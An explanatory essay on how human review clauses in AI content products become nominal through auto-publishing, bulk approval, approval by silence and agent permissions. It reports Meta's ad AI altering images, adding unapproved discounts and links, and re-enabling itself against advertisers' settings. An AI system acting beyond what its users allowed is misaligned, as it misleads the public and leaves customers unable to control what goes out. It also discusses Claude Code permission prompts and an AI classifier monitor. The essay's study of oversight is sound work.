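# Human review requirements in AI products and the automation features that make them nominal

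## What human review clauses are and how review can fail

A human review clause is a term in a contract, usage policy or product document that requires a person to check AI output before anyone publishes it or acts on it. Companies that supply AI models write such clauses, as do the smaller companies that build writing and marketing tools on those models. Many products with these clauses also offer scheduling, auto-publishing or bulk approval, which can publish output that nobody has read, so a clause's wording alone does not determine whether anyone reads the output.

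Suppose a small dental practice uses an AI tool to run its social media accounts. At the end of the month, the tool writes thirty posts for the next month. The terms the practice accepted at sign-up require a person to review each post. The office manager loads all thirty into the queue, means to read them later, and forgets. The queue publishes one each night, including one that advertises a whitening discount that ended in spring.

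The practice is made up, but the combination of terms and features is real. Postibo, a small vendor of AI-generated marketing content, makes its customers "responsible for reviewing every piece of generated content before publishing it", but also lets them queue posts in bulk for any future time, with staggered timing across platforms. One small vendor doesn't show what the whole market does, and scheduling is harmless in itself, because a manager can read thirty posts on Friday and then queue them. But unless the product adds a check, queued posts are published on schedule whether or not anyone has read them.

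### Who the parties are

The provider is the company that supplies the AI model or the product built on it. Often there are two providers, because the maker of a marketing tool rents its model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The developer's rules then apply to the tool's users too. Under SocialScale's *Terms of Service*, for example, users of its social media agents also agree to follow the policies of whichever model developers their account relies on.

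The duty to review usually falls on the customer, the person or organisation that uses the product (here, the dental practice). Providers commit to much less review themselves. Blaze, which makes a marketing tool for small businesses, reserves the right in its *Terms of Service* (2025) to screen content in advance but disclaims any obligation to do so. SocialScale does not routinely monitor what its customers publish.

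The reviewer is whoever reads the output, but review clauses tend to address "you", meaning the account holder, and don't specify who that reader is. In a larger firm it may be a manager, and in an agency it may be the agency's client. In a small business it is often the customer, who bought the tool to save time and may be reluctant to spend that time on review.

The last person involved is the reader. This is the patient who sees the whitening offer or, when the output is used to make a decision, the person affected by it, such as a job applicant or a tenant. Readers are not parties to the contract, so the clause gives them no duties or rights. They also usually cannot tell whether anyone checked what they are reading. Yet errors mislead them, and any claim that review protects people has to hold for them.

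### How the duty moved to the customer

In the first years of commercial language models, the provider did some of the checking. OpenAI's former application rules show how that work passed from the provider to others.

When OpenAI (2020) launched its API, which lets other companies build products on its models, it required a review of every application before launch. OpenAI considered how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. It listed keeping "a human in the loop" among the design constraints that could make text generation safer, alongside content filters and limits on length. So human review began, at OpenAI at least, as one of several safety measures.

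OpenAI would not accept some products. The changelog of its *Usage policies* (2026) has an entry for 26 February 2021 that reads, in full, "Clarified the impermissibility of Tweet and Instagram generators." Under that rule, the dental practice's tool could not have run on OpenAI's models. The entry gives no reason, but OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) offers a likely one. It gives fully automated copywriting as an example of a use that can benefit content creators and still be bad for "the information ecosystem as a whole".

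According to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), more than 300 applications were generating an average of 4.5 billion words a day by March 2021, too many for OpenAI's staff to read. The company instead reviewed applications and required developers to build in measures such as rate limits, user verification or a human in the loop before launch. OpenAI checked that the product allowed for someone to read each text, but the reading was already the customer's job.

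OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy*, from the GPT-3 period, instructed anyone posting the model's output to social media to "manually review each generation" first and to attribute the content to their own name or company. Authors of books and stories written partly with the model had to disclose its role, and the policy added that "it is a human who must take ultimate responsibility for the content being published". OpenAI offered these authors stock wording stating that the author had reviewed, edited and revised the text and took ultimate responsibility for it.

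Then the provider's half of the arrangement fell away, in steps:

- In November 2021 OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list for its API, while still reviewing applications before they went live.
- On 25 October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval after they submitted an application, as long as they complied with its policies. A developer in *New Open AI App Review Process*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, called the new system "a sort of self-assessment", with the app's owner responsible for whatever went wrong.
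- On 9 November 2022 it stopped requiring developers to register their applications at all, and turned to a mix of automated and manual monitoring. In the notice that a developer quoted in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, the company expected this to prevent misuse more effectively and to reduce "up-front friction for developers".

OpenAI's reasoning is fair in that monitoring covers what an application actually does, while a pre-launch review covers what its developer plans. But monitoring was a poor replacement for checking human review. A company that monitors its API can see what people ask for and what the model returns, but it generally cannot see whether anyone read the text before posting it, because the post looks the same either way. In a pre-launch review, the provider could ask how a human would be involved. After November 2022, it relied on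 the customer's promise instead.

OpenAI kept human review in its rules. Its *Usage policies* (February 2023) barred tailored legal or financial advice "without a qualified person reviewing the information", and still referred people who used output in livestreams and demonstrations to the sharing policy. OpenAI now requires human review for high-stakes actions in areas such as credit, housing and medicine. For output in general, its terms call for human review "as appropriate", according to ConductAtlas.

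AI21 set a different limit. In undated guidelines for its own models, it let developers launch without approval but forbade them to post output automatically anywhere public where more than 100 people might see it. A developer could build a bot for a seven-person team channel, but not a Twitter bot "unless each tweet is checked by a human before it is ...". This rule is about as exact as review clauses get, but AI21 relied on the developer's word that someone had checked the tweets.

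### Three ways review fails

Review fails most simply when nobody reads the output. In the dental practice example, thirty AI-written posts were published unread because somebody forgot to check them. Customers can also skip review on purpose. According to Social Studio's *Automate Posts*, a help page for a tool that fills a business's social media calendar, customers who switch on Auto-Approval get a month of content published with "no manual review needed". They receive an email about a week before the month begins and can edit or delete posts. PulseMarketing HQ's *Terms of Service* (2026) cover a similar service, in which AI writes and publishes posts for small businesses on a schedule. The controls the company lists are editing the brand profile, pausing, disconnecting the account, and deleting posts after they have appeared, when people may already have read them.

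Social Valet, another vendor, says auto-approval is the feature that "most directly trades your oversight for speed", and advises customers to leave it off until they have reviewed several weeks of posts and found them consistently good. Auto-approval may well be sensible after that for a café's posts about its cakes, but it is not the same as reviewing each post. Good posts in March are weak evidence that a post about a discount ending in April will be accurate, since the tool may write just as fluently about an offer that has expired.

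Review also fails when somebody approves content without examining it, which is known as rubber-stamping. If the practice's tool had an approve button, the office manager could clear all thirty posts in under a minute while on the phone to a patient. The system would then hold thirty approval events, each accurately recording that an identified person accepted a particular version of a post. These records would look excellent even though nobody had read the posts.

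Review can also fail when somebody examines the output and misses an error. A dental practice manager may read every AI-written post carefully and still approve one that wrongly calls a treatment safe during pregnancy, because the post is well written and she is not a dentist. Even a dentist might miss the error because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself.

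Each of these failures needs different evidence. A product's settings and logs can show that nobody looked. Detecting approval without examination requires comparing the number of items approved with the time spent on them. Finding out whether careful reviewers miss things requires giving them items with known faults and counting how many they stop. The order of these checks matters, because it is pointless to measure how well people read posts that go out before anyone opens them. Fixing one failure can also cause the next. The approve button stopped posts from going out unattended, but it let the manager approve them without reading them.

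The first two kinds of failure produce nominal review, which exists in the terms or the records but could not have changed what was published. The manager who read the pregnancy claim and let it pass did real review, but did it badly. Her review would be nominal if she had no way of knowing better, for example because nobody had given her the clinical facts and she had no dentist to ask. Review is also nominal when the reviewer spots the fault but has no power to stop the post.

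### Oversight or blame

Providers could plausibly write these clauses to produce oversight or mainly to settle who takes the blame, and a single clause can do both.

The case for human review is that customers know things the provider doesn't. A dental practice knows when its discount ends and OpenAI doesn't, so someone at the practice could catch a wrong date in seconds, for far less than any provider would spend to find it. Language models do make errors that look fine to anyone without local knowledge, so it is sensible to require review by someone who has it. The history offers some evidence that OpenAI wanted review to catch errors. When it asked for a human in the loop, it was also vetting applications, which a company seeking only to protect itself from blame would not do. Products can also enforce the rule. Blaze's *How to use Approvals* describes an optional setting that holds every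 post until someone in the customer's workspace explicitly approves it.

The argument that review clauses serve to assign blame starts with what happens when the customer does not review. Under Riseo's *Terms of Service* (2026), which cover a marketing tool for health and wellness businesses, the default is that nothing goes out until the customer clicks Approve. Customers can opt in to an autopilot that publishes without showing them each post. To do so, they tick two boxes, confirm by email, see a preview of the first post a day ahead, and consent again every 90 days. These steps record the customer's agreement to a risk, but after the first post nobody has to read anything. In either mode the customer remains "the publisher of all content", has to verify its accuracy before publication, and covers Riseo's costs if somebody sues. The customer's responsibility is the same whether or not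 any review took place, so it does not seem to depend on review.

Under SocialScale's terms, customers warrant that they have reviewed and approved AI-generated content before publication "(or have accepted the risks of autonomous publishing)". A customer can therefore skip the review only by accepting the risk. The terms also make customers responsible for reviewing content before publication "particularly when using autonomous publishing modes", even though people choose those modes to avoid that work.

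Marketing can conflict even more sharply with the terms. According to Girton's *Turn automatic content publishing on or off*, Blaze generates and posts content to all connected platforms by default, and only one plan includes the setting that holds posts for approval. Blaze's terms make customers "entirely responsible" for their content, including outputs, and tie the accuracy of results to customers' "review and verification". On its sales page, however, Blaze says the time an owner needs to spend is "Zero. That's the point." An owner who believed the sales page would verify nothing and still be responsible for every post.

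The best argument for such terms is that people who are liable for mistakes have a reason to look for them. The law often relies on this incentive. It works when the person who bears the risk knows about it and has the time and means to act. A practice owner meets none of these conditions if she accepted the terms with one click, bought the tool because she had no time, and never sees a post before it appears.

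The effect of a human review clause depends on what happens to an item that nobody has reviewed. If the product holds the item, a person at least has to act before it goes out. If the item goes out on schedule and the only consequence is that the customer is responsible for it, the clause functions as an indemnity.

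## Tracing the route from draft to publication

A customer can find out whether a product holds or releases an unread item by mapping the states the item passes through from draft to publication. In a simple map, the AI drafts a post, a person approves it, someone schedules it, and the tool publishes it.

Some vendors document the route themselves. Ai-Mee's *Post Approval Workflow*, a help page for an AI marketing assistant, lists the states as new, pending review, approved, scheduled and published, plus rejected, after which a post goes no further. If the owner asks for a change, the assistant revises the draft and sends it back for another review.

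The goal is to find any path that reaches "published" without passing through "approved". The hypothetical dental practice's tool had such a path because the office manager could put drafts straight into the queue.

### The same-version test

One question settles whether anyone can skip review: does every published version have an earlier approval event by a person for that same version? Suppose the practice's tool keeps a full log, and the manager checks four of March's posts against it:

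| Post | Approval event | Publication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Version 1, office manager, 28 February | Version 1, 4 March | Passes |
| 9 | Version 1, office manager, 28 February | Version 2, 9 March | Fails: the text changed after approval |
| 15 | Version 1, "system", 14 March | Version 1, 15 March | Fails: no person approved it |
| 22 | Version 1, office manager, 23 March | Version 1, 22 March | Fails: approval came a day late |

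In a tool that shows only a green "approved" label, all four posts would look the same.

A customer can run the test on a whole month by exporting the published items and the approval events, matching them by item and version, and counting the published items without a match. If 27 of 30 match, the other three have no recorded approval for the version that was published. Some tools don't number versions, so the customer has to compare the published text with the approved text. If the tool didn't keep the approved text either, nobody can show that a person approved what readers saw.

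Deciding what counts as a new version takes some judgement. Resizing a photo for a phone screen rarely counts, but changing the words, a price, a date or what a picture depicts does.

A single post published without review proves that review can be bypassed, but a month without one is weaker evidence that it can't, since nobody may have used the bypass during that time. An evaluator can also test the product directly by using a test account to queue an unapproved post, edit an approved one, and let a deadline pass, then checking what gets published.

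The test also sets a low bar. It can show that a person accepted the right version, but not that the person read it.

### Publishing on a timer

Scheduled publishing bypasses human review when unapproved drafts can enter the queue, or when the tool writes and publishes posts by itself. The user sees a calendar of upcoming posts, or perhaps nothing until the posts are live. The log records no human action between drafting and publication.

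Postly, which sells software for scheduling social media posts, warns in *Human Review Is the Most Important Step in AI Social Publishing* that AI models "frequently hallucinate facts, URLs, and technical specifications." It wants a person to check every link and tagged account and to ask whether the post is still appropriate, since a scheduled joke can go out on the day of a disaster.

Postly's sales page for its blogging product, *AI Blog Writing, SEO & Auto-Publishing to WordPress*, advertises an Auto-Post mode that is "Truly Hands-Free". The customer supplies a template or a file and sets a frequency, and the tool writes each article, adds images and publishes it. In Postly's example, the tool reads a file of prices and publishes an article of 1,200 to 1,800 words every day. The customer reviews the posts after they are live, through links in a log.

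Postly's advice on review concerns social posts, while Auto-Post publishes only to blogs, and the company recommends manual mode for a customer's most important articles. But Postly wants review because models invent facts, and they can invent a price in a blog article as easily as in a caption.

Postibo's rule is stricter than Postly's advice. Postibo tells customers, "Do not publish Postibo outputs without a human review pass." Yet its *Posts, carousels, sliders, and videos across 15 social networks, on your schedule* advertises bulk scheduling as "one operation". According to *Full blog posts with photos, FAQ schema, and keyword research baked in*, Postibo shows customers an editable preview of every blog post before it goes live, but a preview doesn't ensure that anyone reads the post. Postibo passes the test only if its queue blocks posts that nobody has accepted, and its feature pages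 don't describe such a block. The product is still in early access, so this could change.

Larger vendors also sell both routes. HubSpot, which supplies marketing and sales software, wrote a partner FAQ around the 2024 launch of its Breeze agents. The FAQ describes a social media agent that drafts posts for the user's "review and approval". It also describes a sales agent, then in private beta, with two modes. In the semi-autonomous mode, the user reviewed the emails and started the outreach by hand. In the fully autonomous mode, the agent would "write and send emails without human review", although users could look at the emails at any time.

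A single setting can determine whether a person has to approve a draft before it is published. WooBeWoo's *The Best AI Auto Content Generator with Post Scheduler* promotes a WordPress plugin that turns items from a news feed into blog posts. Users choose "Do not publish" to approve each post themselves, or "Published" for full automation. Social Valet gives going away for a while as one reason to turn on auto-approval, but owners are least likely to notice a bad post while they are away.

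These are a few vendors' own descriptions of their products, and they can't show how common such settings are across the market.

### Bulk approval

With bulk approval, a person still acts before publication. SMBcrm, a vendor of customer-management software, lets a business send a client a link to planned posts. The client sees each post's image, caption, platform and scheduled time, and can accept or reject posts individually or use "Approve All". AesthetixCRM describes an almost identical feature.

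One click can log thirty valid approvals, so a month of posts passes the test even if the client never scrolled past the first one. Someone still has to work out how long the client had to review each post.

Identical timestamps are an ambiguous clue, because Ai-Mee's review wizard takes the owner through the posts one at a time but saves all the decisions at the end. An owner who spent an hour reading could leave much the same trace as one who clicked once. A log that also recorded when the owner opened each post would help distinguish the two.

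Approval links also raise a question about the "person" part of the test. A client can forward the link and its password to an assistant, so the log may identify which link was used more reliably than who used it.

Some tools leave out bulk approval. According to SocialBu's *Managing Posts in "Awaiting Approval"*, users cannot approve several posts at once. A manager can still approve thirty posts without reading them, but the tool shows her each one first.

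### Approval by silence

Some systems treat a missed review deadline as consent to publish. The user sees a request with a due date, if they see it at all. The log records the deadline passing and then the publication, but no action by any person.

Amazon's Review Listing Changes tool shows brand owners the changes that Amazon's AI proposes to their product pages and lets them agree or disagree. It launched on 16 February 2026, according to Dougal_Amazon in *Engage With Amazon*. If brand owners don't respond within 14 days, the change "will be published automatically", according to Amazon's *Use new dashboard to view changes to your brand's product detail pages*. Amazon staff told sellers that the tool's predecessor had no way to opt in or out.

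The accompanying wording makes this more than an ordinary default. In *Review Listing Changes Tool*, another staff member, Michelle_Amazon, explains the 14-day rule and then adds, "By using any proposed content, you agree that you have reviewed it". The seller also agrees that the content is accurate and legal. On a natural reading, a seller who was on holiday for two weeks has agreed that she reviewed a text she has never seen.

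It is doubtful that sellers would notice a proposal in time. Sellers asked for alerts under both announcements, and one wanted them so as not to "have to keep checking the page every day". Shortly before new title rules took effect in July, another seller reported that Amazon's link to the tool led to a different page.

The title rules made the deadline matter more. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital advertising, reported that Amazon's AI began recommending shorter titles on 27 July for listings over the new length limit, and that brand owners had the same 14 days to respond. By then, more than 984 million titles had changed since June, though PPC Land does not separate sellers' own edits from AI rewrites.

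Amazon has a reasonable case for publishing listing changes when sellers don't respond. Many never do, and a wrong or non-compliant listing would otherwise stay up for good. Amazon excludes prices and legally sensitive details from automatic changes, and sellers can ask for corrections later. This supports publishing some changes without review, but it doesn't justify treating them as reviewed.

Agencies can get the same result by contract. HeyOrca, which sells approval software to agencies, says many of them use "no response means approval" policies with slow clients. An agency employee might then press the button, and the log would show that a real person approved the right version, even though the client, who knows when the discount ends, had not looked at it.

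### Changes made after approval

Suppose the office manager approves a post offering a free check-up to new patients. A colleague then asks the AI to shorten it, and the shorter version leaves out "new". The user still sees the "approved" label. If the log tracks versions, it shows approval of version 1 and publication of version 2.

A tool can prevent this by locking approved posts or by cancelling the approval when somebody edits one. SocialBu's *Content approvals* describes a lock that allows only the approver to edit a post once it is approved. In SocialCal's *Team Approvals troubleshooting*, any change to the content sends the post back for review. The page suggests adding and removing one character in the caption to force a second look. This method can lead to unnecessary reviews, which take a few extra clicks.

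### Variants nobody previewed: Meta's ads

A platform can also change an item after the customer hands it over. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, offers advertisers a set of AI tools called Advantage+. Some rewrite text, extend images or generate new backgrounds, so that different people see different versions of an ad. The advertiser sees the ad she uploaded and perhaps a preview of some variants. If her company logged her approval, that approval covers the original.

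*Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API*, Meta's guide for developers, says advertisers "are responsible for previewing ad creative featuring AI-generated creatives" before publication. But the previews can be inadequate. According to the guide, when an advertiser asks for generated backgrounds, Meta makes several and delivers the one the audience is most likely to respond to. If the live preview isn't ready, the advertiser gets a stock preview marked as pending, so can't yet judge the picture customers will see.

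An advertiser may also get AI changes it did not ask for. In June 2026 the outdoor retailer REI ran an Instagram ad for a Van Rysel bicycle, using a photograph from a real shoot. PPC Land (2026) reported that the published picture had a second pair of handlebars growing out of the saddle, illegible text on the frame and a missing crank arm. The ad stayed up for about a week, until people on Reddit and Instagram ridiculed it. REI told Fast Company that Meta had "auto-enrolled" it in an AI personalisation tool, which had altered the supplier's image. REI has since left the tool.

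Somebody at REI could have reviewed the altered image before publication only if they had known there would be one. REI could have caught the error sooner by looking at its live ad, but that is monitoring, and by then customers have seen the ad.

Business Insider spoke to eight advertisers and agency executives, and all said that cleaning up after Meta's AI had become routine, according to The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools*. Several agencies described a bug that switched AI settings back on. Meta's spokesperson replied that under its terms AI can make mistakes and it is "the advertiser's responsibility to review the AI outputs".

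Meta spokesperson Alisha Swinteck said in Marketing Brew's *How Meta's AI push is changing ad creation* (2026) that since March 2026 Meta has saved an advertiser's decision to opt out of its AI creative tools and applied it to later campaigns. Before that, the setting could return to a default opt-in. She also said that Meta doesn't penalise advertisers who opt out.

Complaints have continued. In August an agency's media supervisor said that Meta still enabled some AI enhancements by default (Gray, 2026, *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools*). EMARKETER's *Meta's AI ad tools are creating new risks for marketers* relays reports that bugs turn on features that are off by default. One executive said this had affected most of their 15 clients on Meta.

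An ad may also change after someone approves it. The head of the agency Formada Social wrote that when her staff duplicate approved ads, "AI features re-enable themselves" and generate new visuals (quoted in Marketing Brew, 2026). *Meta's Auto-Enabled Features*, by the British agency Bronco, describes an option to show products that switched on overnight in a client's running ad. The ad then began to display items the client no longer sold.

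In October, Rijo (2026) reported in *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* that new terms, effective October 30, made advertisers alone responsible for the AI's edits. Agencies told him that Meta's tools had added links, translations and AI images to ads without anyone opting in, and one agency, Exverus, pulled live ads. A week after the terms took effect, Hutchinson (2026) covered reports in *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts* that the tools had shown customers discount offers from advertisers who had turned promotions off. The dental practice had the same problem with an unapproved offer, but these advertisers had set the control correctly.

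Nearly all of these reports come from unhappy advertisers and agencies, and Meta says that millions of advertisers find value in the tools. So the reports can't show how often Meta's AI alters an ad against the advertiser's wishes. The same-version test doesn't depend on how often this happens, however. If the accounts of REI and the agencies are accurate, an ad can reach the public in a version that the advertiser never saw, and a duty to preview can't cover that version.

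### Publishing through an API

Software can publish by sending instructions through an API, without anyone opening the tool's dashboard. If the approval step exists only in the dashboard, these instructions bypass it. The user sees nothing until the item is live, and the log shows a request from an API key or an account.

Meta's ad API leaves room for someone to review generated text. When a developer creates an ad through the API and asks for AI text, Meta lists the suggested texts and sets the ad to "paused" by default, so someone can read them before a second instruction makes the ad active. This is a good default, though Meta's guide mentions it only for text, not for images or backgrounds. Its value also depends on who sends the second instruction. A script could send it a moment after the first, and the log would look as if the ad had waited for a decision.

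The name in a log can mislead too. Postly connects to a customer's blog with a WordPress application password, which belongs to a user's account. WordPress may then list an article under the office manager's name even though the tool wrote and published it. To apply the test, the customer has to know whether the person named in the log took the action or only created the password the tool used.

### Agents with standing permission

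Some AI agents can now publish text as well as write it. In March 2026 WordPress.com let agents such as Claude and ChatGPT create and change content on its customers' sites. The Next Web's *WordPress.com lets AI agents write, publish, and manage your site* (2026) describes several safeguards. The agent states what it plans to do and asks for confirmation before each action, new posts start as drafts, and an activity log records everything. Users with the contributor role can't publish, so agents working for them can't either.

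This design can pass the test only if the user opens the draft. A user who confirms "I will publish the post about whitening" is approving a description of the post, which could be accurate even if the post has the wrong price.

Coding agents show most clearly how people respond to such requests over time. In these products, people approve output that the software acts on. Anthropic's Claude Code, which writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer, originally asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%.

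A high approval rate can be consistent with careful review. Anthropic thinks most of the requests are for safe, routine commands, which a careful reviewer would accept, but it also suspects that many users approve by reflex. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of the difference between plans and commands must arise because plans invite discussion. Even so, people evidently push back when the agent 's requests are infrequent enough and concern something they care about.

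Many users stop the requests altogether:

- 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests.
- 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.
- As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules cover programs such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing any command.

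An Anthropic study from February, which The Greek Courier (2026) reposted, found that longer-standing users more often let Claude run without any manual approval, so the habit seems to grow with experience. Anthropic interpreted this as users steadily gaining trust and also adjusting the product to their preferences.

With standing permission, the user sees the agent working without interruption. The log might show that the user changed a setting in May and that the agent has run thousands of commands since. The user gave approval before those commands existed, so there was no version of them to approve.

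Anthropic has since moved away from asking users for approval. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on most of its individual and team plans start in "auto mode" unless the user has chosen another default. In this mode, a second AI system checks the riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode fails the same-version test by design, because the approver is a machine. Anthropic argues that the machine is the better checker, citing an experiment in which it stopped far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. The company has an interest in that conclusion, since uninterrupted agents get more work done. But it describes the change openly and still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

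### A queue that keeps review intact

Scheduling is still compatible with review if the reviewer approves the text before it enters the queue and any later edit cancels that approval. The delay then doesn't change the text the reviewer approved.

In Zoho Social, a scheduling tool, a team member writes a post, picks a date and sends it for approval. The approver opens the post and accepts it, or rejects it with a comment. According to Zoho's *Managing posts*, if someone edits the post after approval, the tool sends it back to the approvers as "a fresh post". Each post therefore goes out in the version the approver accepted, even if she is away when it is published.

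Missed deadlines can also be safe. Metricool's *Social Media Approval Tool* requires approval before publication, and a single rejection stops a post even when there are several reviewers. Simplified, another scheduling tool, leaves a post out of the calendar if it is approved after its slot has passed, and somebody then has to add it by hand. In both tools, nothing is published if reviewers don't respond, which is the reverse of Amazon's rule.

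Checking that the published version matches the approved one won't catch a post that has gone out of date. If the manager approves the whitening offer on Friday and the practice ends it on Monday, Tuesday's post will match what she approved but be false. In a long queue, any post that includes a date or a price needs a second review.

In Zoho, administrators and other users with publishing permission can also publish a post without sending it for approval. SocialCal doesn't let users remove the approval requirement once a post has gone through review, but they can cancel the post and create a new one with the requirement off. Such exceptions can be useful, for example when the practice needs to post an urgent notice that it is closed. But if the practice wants the queue to guarantee review, the accounts used by its AI tool and most of its staff must not be able to publish on their own.

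## Counting whether reviewers have time to review

A queue can hold every post until somebody approves it and still leave that person too little time to read. One line of arithmetic is enough to check for this:

> seconds available per item = 3,600 × reviewers × hours × share of time spent reviewing ÷ items

The 3,600 converts hours into seconds. "Hours" means the time each reviewer has for the job, and the share allows for interruptions. Suppose the dental practice's office manager sets aside two hours for the month's thirty posts but spends half that time on the phone. She has 3,600 × 1 × 2 × 0.5 ÷ 30 = 120 seconds per post, which is probably enough for a short caption.

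The result means little until the customer compares it with the time a real check takes. That time varies a lot between a caption and a loan application, so it's best to measure it. Someone who knows the business can check each fact in a dozen typical items against a reliable source and time the work.

### 1,080 posts in three hours

Suppose a marketing agency runs social media for 36 dental practices, each with 30 posts a month. One account manager approves all 1,080 posts in a three-hour session. Even if she never looks away from the screen, she has 10,800 seconds, or 10 seconds per post.

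A 60-word post takes about 15 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, a fairly normal reading speed. The other times in this table are guesses, which an agency should replace with its own measurements:

| Check | Time per post | Time for 1,080 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Read the post once | 15 seconds | 4.5 hours |
| Also compare the price and date with the client's list | 45 seconds | 13.5 hours |
| Also open the link | 65 seconds | 19.5 hours |

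So the account manager doesn't have time to read every post even once. If she did the full check, she would get through about 166 of the posts, or 15%.

Ten seconds is an average, though. She might spend one second on each of 1,000 posts and about two minutes on each of the other 80. That could be a sensible use of three hours if the 80 were the posts with prices and clinical claims and she had a reliable way of finding them.

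The number of items can also be misleading. If the agency sends the same thirty texts to all 36 practices, the reviewer has six minutes for each text, which is plenty of time to check the wording. But a text about a whitening discount can be true for 35 practices and false for the last one, so she would still need to check the facts that differ between clients.

### Fifty-two articles in a day

The same calculation applies to a real newsroom. In *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, written for the journalism trade publication Press Gazette, Waugh (2026) found that one writer at the business news site Quartz had produced at least 52 articles on 8 October, on subjects from dog breeds to cybersecurity. He estimated that the writer produced around 20,000 words a day in total, and described most of the site's AI-assisted content as rewrites from other sources.

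An eight-hour day leaves about 9 minutes per article for everything, including choosing the story and producing, reading, correcting and publishing the draft.

A reviewer would have time to read the day's articles, since 20,000 words take less than an hour and a half at 240 words a minute. Checking facts takes much longer. If each article contains ten claims worth checking and each check takes two minutes, checking the day's articles would take 1,040 minutes, or more than 17 hours.

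The ten claims per article and two minutes per claim are assumptions, and the answer depends on them. At one minute per claim, the checking still takes longer than the whole working day. With five claims per article at one minute each, it takes a little over four hours and leaves about four minutes per article for all the other work, which a very fast reviewer could just about manage.

This calculation shows a limit on capacity but doesn't prove what the writer or anyone else at Quartz did. A colleague may have checked the articles, or the writer may have worked a longer day or prepared some of them earlier. A close rewrite of a reliable source also needs fewer checks than original reporting. The numbers do justify asking who else checked the articles, and when.

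Newsrooms can also use AI without cutting the time per story. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Cleveland newsroom with an AI "rewrite desk". Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk day to day, said that reporters produced the same number of stories per week as before and saved enough time for an extra day of reporting in the field. She isn't a neutral source, but if she is right, AI saved time that the newsroom didn't use to publish more stories.

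### What approval logs can prove

An approval log shows the number of items and sometimes the hours. If the tool records when a reviewer opened the queue and when she approved the last post, the time between them is the most she could have spent on the posts in the tool. She may have read them elsewhere, such as in a spreadsheet a colleague sent the day before, so a very short gap is a reason to ask her rather than proof that she read nothing.

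Logs can also put a ceiling on the catch rate, the share of faulty items that reviewers stop or correct. Suppose an agency's AI drafts 10,000 posts and 1% of them, or 100 posts, contain a fault. The log shows that reviewers rejected or corrected 0.3% of all posts, or 30. Even if every one of those 30 posts was faulty, the reviewers caught only 30 faults out of 100. In general:

> catch rate ≤ share of items rejected or corrected ÷ share of items that are faulty

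The true catch rate could be much lower than 30%, because reviewers also change good posts, for example to remove an emoji. If they change 3% of posts when only 1% are faulty, the ceiling on the catch rate is above 100%, and the log is no use for estimating it.

To use this bound, the agency has to know how many drafts were faulty before review, which isn't in the log. It can have someone carefully check a random sample of drafts. The sample has to be large, since 300 drafts with a 1% fault rate contain only about three faults.

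Another way to estimate how many faults reviewers catch is to count those found after publication. If reviewers changed 30 posts and clients later found faults in 70 others, the reviewers caught at most 30 out of 100. Clients won't notice every fault, so this method overstates the share that reviewers catch.

A high approval rate alone isn't enough to tell whether reviewers are careful, because careful reviewers also approve good output. If reviewers approve 99.7% of posts and 0.3% are faulty, they may have caught every fault. If 5% are faulty, the same approval rate means they caught at most 6% of the faults. For the same reason, the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests wasn't enough to determine how carefully users read them.

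The dental practice can't learn much from such a small log. With thirty posts a month and a 1% fault rate, a fault appears roughly once every three months, so a month in which the manager changes nothing is normal.

### Cigna's claims reviews

The best-documented dispute about review time involves the American health insurer Cigna and its older code-matching software, which Cigna says is not AI. The arrangement is still familiar, since the software identifies claims to deny and a professional signs off on the denials in bulk.

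In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The software checks whether a test a doctor has billed for matches the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. Cigna pays the claims that match and sends the rest to a medical director, a doctor it employs, who signs the denials. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 denials took about 10 seconds, or 0.2 seconds each. The two figures differ, but both are too short for a doctor to open a patient's file.

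Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions in a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give a different one.

The time formula offers a check that doesn't depend on the disputed figure. An internal spreadsheet that ProPublica saw attributes 121,000 denials in January and February 2022 to one medical director. If she had worked eight hours on each of the about forty working days in those months and handled only PxDx claims, she would have had 9.5 seconds per claim. This calculation still relies on the spreadsheet. Former Cigna doctors said its numbers were total denials, and Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about them.

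Whether 9.5 seconds is too short depends on what the doctor has to check. According to Cigna's part of the filing, medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. A doctor who knows the policy could probably compare two codes in a few seconds. But regulators told ProPublica they expect medical directors to examine patient records and use their expertise, and former employees said the doctors in this system did neither.

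If a doctor takes five minutes per file, which is another assumption, reviewing 300,000 denials would take 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection manually would mean hiring many more medical directors. Former executives also said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for inexpensive tests than to deny them.

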